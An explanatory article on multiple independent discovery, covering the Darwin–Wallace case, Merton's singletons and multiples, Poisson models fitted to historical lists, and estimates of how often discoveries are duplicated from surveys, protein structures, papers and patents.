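# Multiple independent discovery and invention as recombination

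## What multiple discovery and recombination mean

Multiple discovery is the finding of the same thing by two or more people who do not know of each other's work. The best-known case is the theory of natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out and which reached the public under both names in 1858. Multiple discovery happens often enough that sociologists have built a theory on it. They argue that discoveries come once a culture has accumulated the necessary knowledge and tools, and that it matters little which person makes them. A related theory of invention holds that people make new things by combining old ones. Writers often mix both theories with a third idea, that people owe most of their competence to what others have handed down.

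### Darwin and Wallace

In February 1858 Wallace, an English naturalist then on the island of Ternate in the Malay Archipelago, wrote an essay on how varieties of animals turn into new species. He posted it to Darwin and asked him to pass it on to the geologist Charles Lyell if it seemed interesting enough. Darwin had held the same theory for about twenty years without publishing any of it. In *To Charles Lyell*, his letter of 18 June, Darwin wrote, "I never saw a more striking coincidence", and said that Wallace could not have made a better short abstract of Darwin's 1842 sketch. A week later, in a second letter *To Charles Lyell*, Darwin asked whether he could still publish honourably.

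Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker settled the matter by sending both men's work to the Linnean Society of London, a natural history society. Darwin and Wallace's *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties* presents the documents by date: an extract from a manuscript that Darwin had copied out in 1844, part of a letter he sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in September 1857, and Wallace's essay. In their covering note, Lyell and Hooker wrote that Darwin had been inclined to hold his manuscript back in Wallace's favour, and that they were thinking of the interests of science as well as of priority. Macmillan's *In Darwin's Shadow* describes the plan more bluntly, as a way to establish Darwin's precedence. No discussion followed the reading on 1 July, and neither author attended, because Darwin was mourning a young son and Wallace was still in the archipelago. Lyell and Hooker wrote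 that both men had "unreservedly" placed their papers in their hands, but less than two weeks had passed since Darwin's first letter, too little time for anyone to have asked Wallace.

Darwin and Wallace had read much the same books. *Wallace’s and Darwin’s natural selection theories* (Ginnobili and Blanco, 2017) lists what they had in common. Both travelled overseas as naturalists and read Lyell's *Principles of Geology* on the way. Both knew Edward Blyth's papers, which contain rudiments of the idea of natural selection. Both were prompted by biogeography, the study of which species live where, and especially by islands. Both also connected their discovery with Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), which argues that human numbers tend to outgrow the food supply.

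Both texts depend mainly on Malthus's arithmetic. Darwin imagined eight pairs of birds, of which only four pairs rear young each year, with four young per pair. If the young go on breeding at the same rate, the original sixteen birds become 2,048 in seven years. Wallace started from a single pair and reached nearly ten million in fifteen years. Bird populations do not grow like this, so an enormous number of birds must die every year. To explain which ones die, both men argued that animals differ slightly, that some differences help in finding food or escaping enemies, and that the better-equipped forms therefore last while the others dwindle. Over enough generations the whole population changes, with no obvious limit to how far.

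Darwin and Wallace disagreed about whether conclusions about wild animals could be drawn from domestic ones. Darwin argued that if Bakewell could transform cattle in a few years by choosing which to breed from, nature could do far more in a thousand generations. His letter to Gray begins with this point. Wallace wrote his essay partly to reject any such inference. Naturalists had observed that domestic varieties, left to themselves, tend to return to the parent form, and had taken this as proof that species are fixed. Wallace replied that domestic animals are artificial, sheltered from the struggle that shapes wild ones, and that nothing about wild varieties follows from them. Ginnobili and Blanco suggest that he had Lyell in mind, who had used the reversion argument against the earlier evolutionist Lamarck and was the essay's intended final reader. Wallace continued to dislike the comparison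 with breeding, and according to Christ's College, Cambridge's *What About Wallace?*, he struck out "natural selection" in his copy of *On the Origin of Species* and wrote "survival of the fittest" instead.

Darwin's version also covered more. His 1844 text already includes competition for mates and the spread of seeds on the wind, whereas every case in Wallace's essay is about survival. Ginnobili and Blanco state what the two theories share as a law: individuals whose traits do some job better gain in "aptitude", and if the trait is heritable they leave more offspring. In Darwin's theory, aptitude could mean survival, mating success, fertility, dispersal or usefulness to a breeder, while in Wallace's it meant only survival, which makes his theory one branch of Darwin's. In February 1860, Wallace noted on his copy of the joint paper that his essay agreed almost perfectly with Darwin's book,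 but that the book explained many things he had scarcely thought about, including sexual selection.

### The terms

A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. The term comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) applies it both to near-simultaneous discoveries and to independent rediscoveries made years later. The *grade* of a multiple is the number of its independent discoverers, so a doublet has two and a triplet has three. Natural selection usually counts as a doublet, but Darwin gave grounds for a higher grade. From 1861 he acknowledged that an earlier writer, Patrick Matthew, "clearly saw ... the full force of the principle of natural selection" (quoted in *Parallel Natural Selection Concepts*, Darwin Then and Now).

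A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team has made. A discovery can look like a singleton because publishing it tends to keep others from making it independently. Had Darwin printed his manuscript in 1844, Wallace would very probably have read it, and natural selection would now look like a singleton. Unpublished discoveries, however, can be made again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton, cites his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made.

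A *component* is an existing idea, method, device or material that someone can build into a new one, and *recombination* is making something new by joining components. Darwin and Wallace both used Malthus's arithmetic as a component, but only Darwin used the breeders' results. Wallace took a component of his own from engineering when he compared the weeding-out of ill-proportioned animals to the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities before they grow.

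### Three claims

The duplication claim is that if the actual discoverers had never lived, other people would have made most of their discoveries. Merton stated it most boldly in 1961, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, when he wrote that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that it is the singletons that need special explanation. Talent still matters on his account, because a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser scientists. Two years later he cautioned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified, because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many people worked on it and failed. Natural selection is a fair example. Malthus's essay had been in print for forty years before Darwin used it, and Lyell did not find the theory even though he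 knew the geology and, according to Darwin, wrote excellently on the struggle for life.

The recombination claim is that people build new things from existing components. If any earlier thought counts as a component, this is true by definition, and every discovery is a recombination in the same sense that every sentence is a recombination of words. The claim is informative only if one can identify the components independently of the discovery and could, in some cases, find that one of them did not already exist.

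The inheritance claim is that people who succeed in a domain new to them rely mainly on inherited culture, meaning the knowledge, tools, concepts and methods they got from others.

These claims often appear as one, but none follows from another, and evidence for one may not affect the others. Merton opens his 1963 paper by suggesting that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated in the culture. In this account, something like inheritance is the cause and duplication is the effect. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, in 1917, and William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who listed some 150 multiples in 1922, had helped make this the standard sociological view, and it may be right.

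Duplication can occur without recombination. Two astronomers who see the same unrecorded comet on the same night have made a multiple discovery. Their telescopes came from their culture, but they agree because they looked at the same sky. *Classics in Historiography of Science* makes the general point by arguing that sailors could get their longitude from the Moon only because the Moon's motion really is related to longitude, and that phrenology failed because no such relation holds between the skull and the mind. A shared world can therefore produce duplicates, as can a shared body of knowledge. Darwin and Wallace's case is harder. Both concluded that varieties can depart from the parent type without limit, which contradicted the prevailing opinion among naturalists. That step may amount to no more than Malthus plus heritable variation, or it may be something that neither man inherited and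 both supplied. The fact that both took it does not settle the question.

If anything, it is more natural to expect recombination without duplication. A thousand components allow about 166 million different sets of three, and nobody will ever try most of them. Wallace's steam-engine comparison, a small example, joins a familiar machine to a fact about anatomy, and Darwin's part of the joint paper contains nothing like it.

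Recombination also doesn't imply inheritance, because an inventor may have made some of the components personally. Darwin read about breeding but also studied pigeons himself, almost obsessively according to Ginnobili and Blanco. Even when every component comes from other people, somebody must choose which ones to join and notice when the result works, and the recombination claim leaves open where that skill comes from. The inheritance claim can also hold where nobody discovers anything. For example, a newcomer to a cold country who survives by sewing clothes to a local pattern owes that success to culture.

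These distinctions have a practical use now because engineers train large AI models mostly on human texts, which are part of inherited culture. If human discovery consists mainly of recombining inherited components, a model that has absorbed those components already has most of the raw material, and the remaining question is whether it can pick out good combinations and test them. If important discoveries usually contain a step that nobody inherited, training on texts may leave something out, and it would matter whether people get it by observing the world, by trial and error, or through some faculty that models lack. Multiple discovery alone doesn't rule out either possibility. People on both sides of the dispute over how capable such models can become tend to argue from one of the three claims as if it implied the other two.

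### When two discoveries count as one multiple

Anyone who calls two discoveries a multiple has to decide whether they are the same thing, whether the discoverers worked independently, and how close in time the discoveries were.

Whether two discoveries count as the same depends on how finely one describes them. Darwin thought Wallace's theory was exactly his own. Reading the same essay by Wallace, Ginnobili and Blanco find the same basic concepts but a narrower theory, and they cite Bock and Caponi, who think it an exaggeration to find natural selection there at all. The theory is a doublet if described as "useful variations survive and accumulate", but it belongs to Darwin alone if the description includes breeders and the choice of mates. Coarser descriptions produce more multiples, which affects every attempt to count them. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40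 million journal articles, shows how broad the description can be. It treats papers as the same discovery if they independently displace the same earlier reference, which roughly means that later authors cite the new paper and no longer the old one. On that measure, breakthroughs are multiples rather than singular events. But two papers can displace the same predecessor for quite different reasons, so the finding is about papers that play the same role in the literature, and their contents may differ a good deal.

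Two discoverers are independent if neither got the result from the other, even if they read the same books. If independence required different reading, there would be hardly any multiples, and the theory that shared culture explains them would have nothing to explain. For Darwin and Wallace, one has to check whether either took the idea from the other. Several authors have accused Darwin of taking ideas from Wallace. *Darwin and Wallace at Burlington House* (2013) argues that this accusation requires dismissing Wallace's own accounts of who contributed what. The dated documents are even better evidence. Hooker had read Darwin's manuscript in 1844, and Darwin's letter to Gray, which sets out both natural selection and the way one species branches into many, is five months older than Wallace's Ternate essay.

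Whether Darwin influenced Wallace is less clear. Darwin had told a handful of colleagues about his views, and Ginnobili and Blanco think that word of his belief in evolution, though not necessarily of natural selection, may have reached Wallace. They find no discussion of it in the surviving letters between the two, and Darwin did not believe that Wallace had taken the theory from anything Darwin wrote to him. Ginnobili and Blanco still consider the overlap in wording too great for chance. Shared reading could explain much of it.

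Closeness in time is the loosest of the tests, because Merton's definition allows a gap of years and the length of the gap depends on which events one dates. The Linnean Society heard Darwin's and Wallace's theories on the same evening, but Darwin had reached his by the end of 1838, some nineteen years before Wallace. The two seem simultaneous because Darwin delayed publishing. Long gaps also make independence harder to establish, because the later discoverer has had more chances to hear of the earlier result. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) gives the example of carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow cylinders of carbon. People generally credit them to groups under Donald Bethune at IBM and Sumio Iijima at NEC in the 1990s, but Russian researchers had reported them in the 1950s. If the later groups did not know of the earlier report, the discovery is still a multiple, but it is weaker evidence that the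 culture became ready in the 1990s, since the Russian researchers had managed without the next forty years of knowledge and equipment.

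## Historical lists of multiples and the statistics fitted to them

The oldest evidence for multiple discovery consists of lists. From 1917 onwards, American social scientists collected cases and used them to argue that discoveries are inevitable. Later researchers used the lists to estimate how many discoveries had only one discoverer and how many possible discoveries nobody made, since no list includes either number.

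### The collectors

Kroeber's 1917 paper treats culture as developing by its own processes, whatever the individuals in it are like. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes in *What Technology Wants*, Kroeber described the history of invention as an endless series of parallel cases. He expected some readers to see only chance in them and others to see "a great and inspiring inevitability", and both readings have had defenders since.

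Ogburn and Thomas, sociologists at Columbia University, published the first long list in 1922. According to Kelly, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and found 148 parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know them in advance. One of their examples is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. They asked whether it was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. The example is persuasive because the two components are easy to name and combining them was a short step. Ogburn had a broader theory of how invention depends on a culture's stock of existing elements, but few great scientific discoveries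 divide into parts as neatly as an electric train.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, used a longer list of 264 multiples, which *Is Science Inevitable?* dates to between 1600 and 1950. Later writers usually quote a breakdown of 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 17 quadruplets, which leaves 17 cases with five or more discoverers.

Lemley (2011) applied the argument to patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. American law denies a patent on anything that would be obvious to an ordinary specialist, because patents are meant to encourage inventions that other people could not have made. Lemley argues that other people could have made almost all inventions, including the most famous ones. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone on the same day, before Bell had got his to work. Thomas Edison found a bamboo fibre that made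 a better filament for a bulb that Sawyer and Man had already developed. Robert Fulton was one of at least eight men who developed steamboats, and several American states had granted patents to rival claimants decades before he got his.

Lemley offers several reasons why inventors arrive at the same invention at about the same time. Many of them respond to the same new demand. A sudden fall in the price of some part, such as a battery, makes the same products feasible for everyone at once. Most inventions are one step in a long series, and each step is likely to come soon after the last. Only a few designs can physically work. He adds that the rare true singletons often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment, which makes sense if people who work deliberately all start from the same point.

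The case histories are not equally good evidence of duplication. The telephone is a strong case. The steam engine is weaker, because much of Lemley's argument is that others had built steam engines before James Watt and that Watt contributed one particular design. If so, those earlier builders did not make Watt's invention, and the history mainly shows engineers improving on each other's machines. The only evidence of duplication in it is a very similar patent, which leads Watt's biographer David Miller to think that others were working independently on the same lines. The cotton gin has the same problem. People in Africa and Asia had used roller gins for thousands of years before Eli Whitney patented his gin, which shows that he had predecessors but not that anyone else independently made the same invention.

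### Singletons as interrupted multiples

A list of multiples leaves out singletons, the discoveries made only once. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics fault the theory for failing to account for them. Merton answered that a singleton would usually have become a multiple if its publication had not stopped others from making the same discovery independently.

His best evidence comes from unpublished discoveries, such as Cavendish's. Kelly mentions the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a similar case. These cases are close to natural experiments, because nobody could have learned of the discovery and one can check whether anybody else made it. They probably overstate the rate of duplication, though, because historians recognise a discovery in an old notebook most easily when someone else has since made it. If Cavendish recorded something true that nobody has found since,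 it may just look like a puzzling note.

Some scientists also report abandoning work. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he dropped a set of questions after seeing several other authors follow the same line. If he had continued, he might have added to the number of multiples. Few people record the projects they give up, so there is no way of knowing how often this happens.

Merton relied most on how scientists behave. They keep early work secret, publish too soon to establish a claim, and quarrel over who was first. In a survey of eminent American scientists that Merton cites, rivalry was the most common motive for work after curiosity. Even people reputed to be indifferent to priority cared about it. Sigmund Freud's biographer Ernest Jones wrote that questions of priority bored Freud, but Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud took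 an interest in them. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biography that says its subject was indifferent to priority will probably describe a priority dispute some pages later. John Hedley Brooke, a historian of science, counts this argument from scientists' behavior among the more plausible ones for Merton's thesis.

Working scientists know better than anyone how close their rivals are, so their anxiety is evidence that duplication was a real prospect. But it is weak evidence of how likely duplication was, because a scientist who sees even a one-in-ten chance of losing the credit for years of work has good reason to hurry.

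The thesis is also hard to refute. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes Merton calling it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", that is, one that no evidence could correct. If two people make a discovery, that counts as support, and if only one does, publication must have stopped the others. Testing the thesis requires discoveries that other people had no realistic prospect of making. Whitty describes a candidate from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson made a conjecture about colouring the edges of certain networks, and S. Fisk made the same conjecture at about the same time. The proof came only in 1998, in Tom Fowler's doctoral thesis. It is long and difficult, and it depends on methods that only a small, well-coordinated group of mathematicians used. Whitty thinks the chance of a simultaneous proof must have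 been very remote. So although the conjecture was a multiple, its proof was probably a singleton in Merton's strong sense, at least for that decade.

### Objections to the lists

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that a list of examples shows only that duplication is possible. Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 cases would look the same whether they were most of the important inventions of five centuries or a tiny fraction of them. Lemley cites the list as showing that inventors only rarely have an idea that nobody else develops independently, but a list made up entirely of multiples cannot show that. It would take a sample of inventions chosen without regard to how many people made them, like the one Brian Potter has studied. Lemley also cites a figure that is a share of a defined group: 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather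 than copiers. But companies sue only over patents worth fighting about, and a defendant who did not copy may still have made the invention years after the patent holder.

Most cases on these lists are famous. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that scientists who get more pages in encyclopedias took part in more multiples. Lord Kelvin took part in about thirty. This agrees with Merton's view that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. The same pattern would appear if historians looked harder at famous people, and Kelly notes that only the notebooks of the great get a careful reading. Other habits lower the counts, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Whitty, for example, says that mathematicians think it poor taste to argue about priority and tactfully overlook simultaneous discoveries.

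Often the only evidence of independence is the discoverers' own claim. The rival steamboat builders wanted patents, so each had a financial reason to say that he had taken nothing from the others. Discoveries made under wartime secrecy provide better evidence. During the Second World War, teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States worked on nuclear reactors. Some were enemies, some were wary allies, and some worked in the same country but were forbidden to talk to each other. The physicist Spencer Weart, whose study Kelly describes, found that six of these teams derived the same "four-factor formula" for calculating whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. They had all read the physics published before the war, but they could hardly have copied the formula from each other.

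Even so, the six formulas differed somewhat in their notation, their assumptions and the factors they emphasised. Four of the teams treated the result as mere theory, and only two built it into their experiments. How much this matters depends on what one wants to explain. A physicist could have used any of the formulas to reach roughly the same conclusion about a reactor, but only some of the teams saw that the result was important.

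The economist Jacob Schmookler's main objection to Ogburn and Thomas, in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), was that they confused a class of inventions with a particular invention. "Steamboat" is the name of a class, and two men who each built one may have solved quite different problems. Kelly reports a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, with very different filaments, wires and voltages. With Edison included, the grade is 24 if the invention is a wire that glows when current passes through it, but far lower if it is a bulb that lasted and that people could afford.

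Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, raised a similar problem about the conservation of energy, which textbooks present as a simultaneous discovery of the 1840s. Kuhn examined twelve scientists and found that they had not all said the same thing. In a passage that Whitty quotes, he described the "rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" from which others soon put the theory together. On this account, the twelve men supplied components, and the multiple appeared only when later scientists read the finished theory back into each man's work. This weakens the claim that multiples are duplicate discoveries but gives some support to the claim that discovery is recombination.

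In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, under which a person has made a discovery only if it belongs to the central message of that person's work. He was thinking of economists whom others credited with anticipating John Maynard Keynes because similar ideas appear somewhere in their writings. By this test, Patrick Matthew did not discover natural selection, which he described in the appendix to a book on timber for warships, although Darwin acknowledged that Matthew had anticipated him. The test is reasonable for deciding who deserves credit, but it seems too strict for deciding whether an idea was within reach, because Matthew had certainly reached the idea even though he put it in an appendix.

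*Re-inventing Willis*, a paper on mathematical models that scientists have reinvented, counts a rediscovery only if someone finds the same thing by the same route, so it treats Yule's and Simon's models as different because their mathematics differs. Even so, almost everything in its table has been found at least twice. In the 1840s, Bienaymé and Cournot worked out the mathematics of branching processes, which describe how family lines grow or die out. The table lists six later rediscoveries, the last in the 1940s. Sameness is easiest to check in mathematics, so the table is good evidence that exact duplication happens. But it also lacks a count of all the discoveries its entries were drawn from, so it can't show how common duplication is.

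Grades are even less certain than cases. Kuratowski's theorem, which identifies the networks that can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing, usually counts as a doublet because Frink and Smith found it in the United States at about the same time. Whitty adds that Pontryagin and Alexandrov knew it in Moscow and Menger knew it in Vienna. The grade could be from two to four, depending on what one accepts as a discovery. Any calculation based on grades depends on hundreds of decisions like this one.

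### Discovery as a lottery

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, did such a calculation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples, each grabbing one at random. Some apples end up in one hand, some in two or more, and many in none. The apples are possible discoveries, and the men are scientists.

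The arithmetic follows from a few assumptions. Suppose that *n* people each have a small chance *p* of making a certain discovery, and that no one's success affects anyone else's. The average number of discoverers is then *r* = *np*, which can be called the rate. If *n* is large and *p* is small, the share of possible discoveries with exactly *k* discoverers is

*r*^*k* · *e*^(−*r*) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes other rare, independent events, such as mutations along a chromosome. The share with no discoverer is *e*^(−*r*).

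A list of multiples contains only the cases with two or more discoverers, but that is enough to estimate *r*. Dividing the formula for three discoverers by the formula for two leaves *r*/3. Merton's list has 51 triplets and 179 doublets, a ratio of 0.285, so *r* is about 0.85. At that rate, 43% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, and 37% of those that are made are multiples. The chance that someone else also makes a given discoverer's discovery is higher, at 57%, because each multiple has several discoverers.

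Price set the Poisson mean to one because his model had as many men as apples. With a thousand apples, this gives 264 multiples, the same number as in Merton's list. The numbers of doublets, triplets and so on are also close to Merton's.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Rate 0.85 | Price's rate, 1 | Mixture of rates 0.6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 490 | 368 | 882 |
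| One | unknown | 419 | 368 | 540 |
| Two | 179 | 179 | 184 | 177 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 17 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Five or more | 17 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Multiples among discoveries made | unknown | 37% | 42% | 33% |
| Possible discoveries missed | unknown | 43% | 37% | 52% |

Simonton developed the idea further from 1978 on. According to Kelly, he combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, giving 1,546 cases, and found that the grades followed a Poisson distribution. Simonton took this as evidence against inevitability. If a ripe culture made discoveries nearly certain, the rate would have to be high. At a rate of five, fewer than 1% of possible discoveries would go unmade, and quadruplets and quintuplets would each be about twice as common as doublets. On the actual lists, doublets are by far the largest group, as one would expect if most discoveries only just get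 made. Sociologists had compiled the lists to prove inevitability, but this analysis made them evidence for Kroeber's other reading, that the coincidences are mostly luck.

The argument is clever, but the fit is worse than it looks. The number of quadruplets divided by the number of triplets should equal *r*/4. For Merton's list this ratio is one third, so *r* should be 1.33. At that rate, 52% of discoveries made are multiples and only 26% of possible discoveries are missed. Two neighbouring ratios from the same list give very different estimates. The discrepancy grows for higher grades, where a rate of 0.85 implies about two cases with five or more discoverers, but the list has 17.

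*Is Science Inevitable?* finds the same failure on a larger scale. Li, Lin and Wu refitted Merton's cases, 1,434 of Simonton's, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 groups of breakthrough papers identified from citations. All four datasets had more high grades than a Poisson distribution allows. The citation data are the least reliable of the four because they depend on an index of how far a paper displaces older work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that this index can completely hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the discoverers cites the other. The historical lists do not have this defect, and they show the same excess of high grades.

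Li, Lin and Wu conclude that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that discoveries are inevitable. Inevitability does not follow, because a long tail appears when some discoveries are much easier to make than others. The last column of the table is an invented example in which 1,600 possible discoveries have a rate of 0.6 and another 85 have a rate of 3. It matches Merton's list better than either single rate does. The 85 are almost inevitable, since only about four of them are missed, but more than half of the 1,600 are never made. If the real world is anything like this, the most striking multiples come from a small group of easy or crowded problems and are a poor guide to the rest.

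Estimates of missed discoveries are even more fragile. Adding ten thousand very hard problems to the invented example, each with a rate of 0.01, would produce about a hundred more singletons and, on average, half a doublet. No historian could detect the difference in a list of multiples, but the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes would rise from 52% to 92%. The estimated number of missed discoveries therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that every problem is about equally hard.

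The estimated share of multiples also depends on how thoroughly historians have searched. A discovery with three claimants tends to attract more attention than one with two. If Merton had found all the triplets but only half of the doublets, the true rate would be 0.43, and the share of multiples would fall from 37% to about 20%. No list includes the complete count of singletons that would settle this.

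### What changes when news spreads

All the Poisson models assume that one person's success has no effect on anyone else's. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that treats proofs of a theorem as random arrivals over time, explicitly assumes that researchers work in isolation. This was roughly true of American and Soviet mathematicians during the Cold War, but it is false in most of science, and Merton's case for interrupted multiples depends on its being false.

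In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a rival model, a Poisson process with negative contagion, in which each discovery makes a repeat of it less likely because people who hear of it stop looking. The chance of a first discovery therefore differs from the chance of a second, and a list of multiples provides information mainly about the second.

In a simplified model, somebody eventually solves every problem, and others can still solve it independently until the news reaches them. If an average of *s* further people do so, the ratio of triplets to doublets is *s*/2. Merton's list then gives an *s* of 0.57, which makes 43% of all discoveries multiples, not far from Price's figure. But the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is zero by assumption, whereas it is 43% in the Poisson model with a rate of 0.85. The list gives no reason to prefer either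 model on this point. The simplified model also fits the higher grades poorly, since the ratio of quadruplets to triplets gives an *s* of 1.

The news model also shows how Merton could be right even if multiples were rare. If a new discoverer would turn up every ten years on average and news takes one year to spread, about 90% of discoveries will be singletons, although none of them depended on the person who made it. A low rate of duplication would then be evidence that news spreads quickly, but little evidence about whether discoverers are replaceable.

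The dates of multiples give some evidence that news plays a role. Kelly reports that in Simonton's cases the gap between the first and last discoverer has shrunk over the centuries, as it should if news reaches latecomers sooner. The number of multiples has risen over the same period. Faster news alone would not cause that rise, but growth in the number of scientists or better records of recent work could.

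## How often discoveries are duplicated: surveys, databases and patents

The historical lists cannot show how common duplication is, so researchers have looked for duplicates in broader sets of work, using questionnaires, a database of protein structures, the vocabulary of journal articles and US patent office files. Their estimates range from 0.02% to more than 50%, and much of the variation arises because they differed in what they counted as a duplicate and how much time they allowed between discoverers.

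### Asking scientists

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. According to Clancy, 63% said their work had been "anticipated" at least once, meaning that a rival had published the result first, or "scooped" them. Hagstrom also found that 16% had been scooped more than once. Because a career contains many projects, Clancy puts more weight on a question about respondents' current project, on which 1.2% said they had already been scooped. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being scooped before finishing one is about 2.5%.

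The career figure and the project figure agree if a typical respondent had completed about forty projects. It is harder to explain why only 16% reported being beaten to a result more than once. If this happened to scientists at random, the share should have been about 26%, and higher still if some fields were more competitive than others. Perhaps scientists forget the less important cases, or move to a less competitive subject after the first.

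Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same result. Some will have been beaten to publication by papers they never saw. Others had presumably dropped a project after seeing a rival's paper and no longer thought of it as current work. His question also covered only scientists who had been beaten. The scientist who publishes first has a duplicate too, so if 2.5% of projects are beaten to publication, roughly 5% belong to a multiple.

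### Protein structures

The best data come from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by passing X-rays through protein crystals. Their questions tend to have one right answer, which makes it unusually easy to tell whether two teams have found the same thing. Journals also require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish, and the archive usually keeps the structure hidden for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted two projects as a race if the losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so neither could have copied from the archive. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%.

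In one race, teams in Leiden and at the University of California, Irvine, both determined the structure of the enzyme cytochrome P450cam bound to a partner protein. The Leiden team collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in a less prominent journal. The Leiden scientists learned of the Irvine paper while theirs was under review, and added a note that the two teams had found essentially the same arrangement of the proteins.

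The 5% figure depends on what is counted. Clancy gives 2.9%, citing an earlier version by Hill and Stein (2020), and their companion study, *Competition and Quality in Science* (2025), gives 3% of all structures. Papers often report several structures, and many structures are variants of proteins somebody has already solved. In the companion study, 7% of first structures of a protein were in a race. Of these figures, the 7% is the most relevant to how often a new discovery has a duplicate.

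Even the 7% figure leaves out rivals who were further behind. Hill and Stein used the dates on which teams collected their X-ray data to identify those that had begun experiments but deposited nothing when a competitor's structure came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost at the last stage. They tended to add further structures and write more about the protein's function, and they often built on the winner's result. By the time they published, their papers were no longer simple duplicates. The dates document cases of Merton's interrupted multiples, which are usually a matter of conjecture.

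Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The average guess was 27%, but in the archive this happens about 3% of the time. The guesses were still too high when Hill and Stein compared them only with projects like the one in the question. This weakens Merton's argument from scientists' behaviour, since scientists in at least one secretive and competitive field worry about duplication far more than its frequency justifies.

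### Matching words and citations

In most other fields, researchers have to infer from two papers' wording or citations whether they contain the same idea. Painter and colleagues used wording to study evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They collected technical words that first appeared in the field's articles between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. Clancy reports that 197 of the 3,488 words, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. A new word in this field usually marks an idea borrowed from another field, so the study comes close to measuring how often two people independently make the same recombination.

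The 5.6% could be too high, because one author may have used the new word in two papers. Clancy therefore thinks 2 to 3% is more plausible, although he does not calculate it. The 5.6% could also be too low, because two authors who borrowed the same idea under different names would not count as a match.

The management scholar Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers have similar wording and often appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which editors arrange so that teams can share the credit. The catalogue is useful for studying multiples but is a poor guide to how often they occur, because a pair is included only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three of the papers citing them together have their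 full text available. There would be about 0.4 pairs per hundred eligible papers if one PubMed paper in ten could meet these conditions, and nearly 4 if only one in a hundred could.

Bikard's method also depends on the custom of sharing credit. He notes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that technological inventors work under different rules. Hill and Stein add that the method misses losing papers that are rarely cited and projects that are never published.

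Two studies from 2025 use citations more loosely. *Is Science Inevitable?* groups 12,564 highly cited papers by the earlier work they displaced. It pairs Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix with Franklin and Gosling's from the same year, as independent alternatives to an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results before they finished their model, so the two papers were not independent in the usual sense. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn count a breakthrough as simultaneous even if the same authors published it in two parts. Methods like these can find candidates among millions of papers, but someone still has to read the candidates before using them to calculate a rate of independent discovery.

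### Patents

Until 2013 the right to a US patent generally went to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantively the same thing, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million applications from 1996 to 2012 that led to patents and gets a rate of 0.02%, about a hundredth of the rate for papers. The calculation assumes that every decision involved a real duplicate.

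Patent interferences capture only a very narrow set of duplicate inventions. Both inventors have to apply for a patent, so a case is not counted if one of them hears of the rival invention and gives up. The two applications also have to claim nearly the same thing, which excludes different solutions to the same problem.

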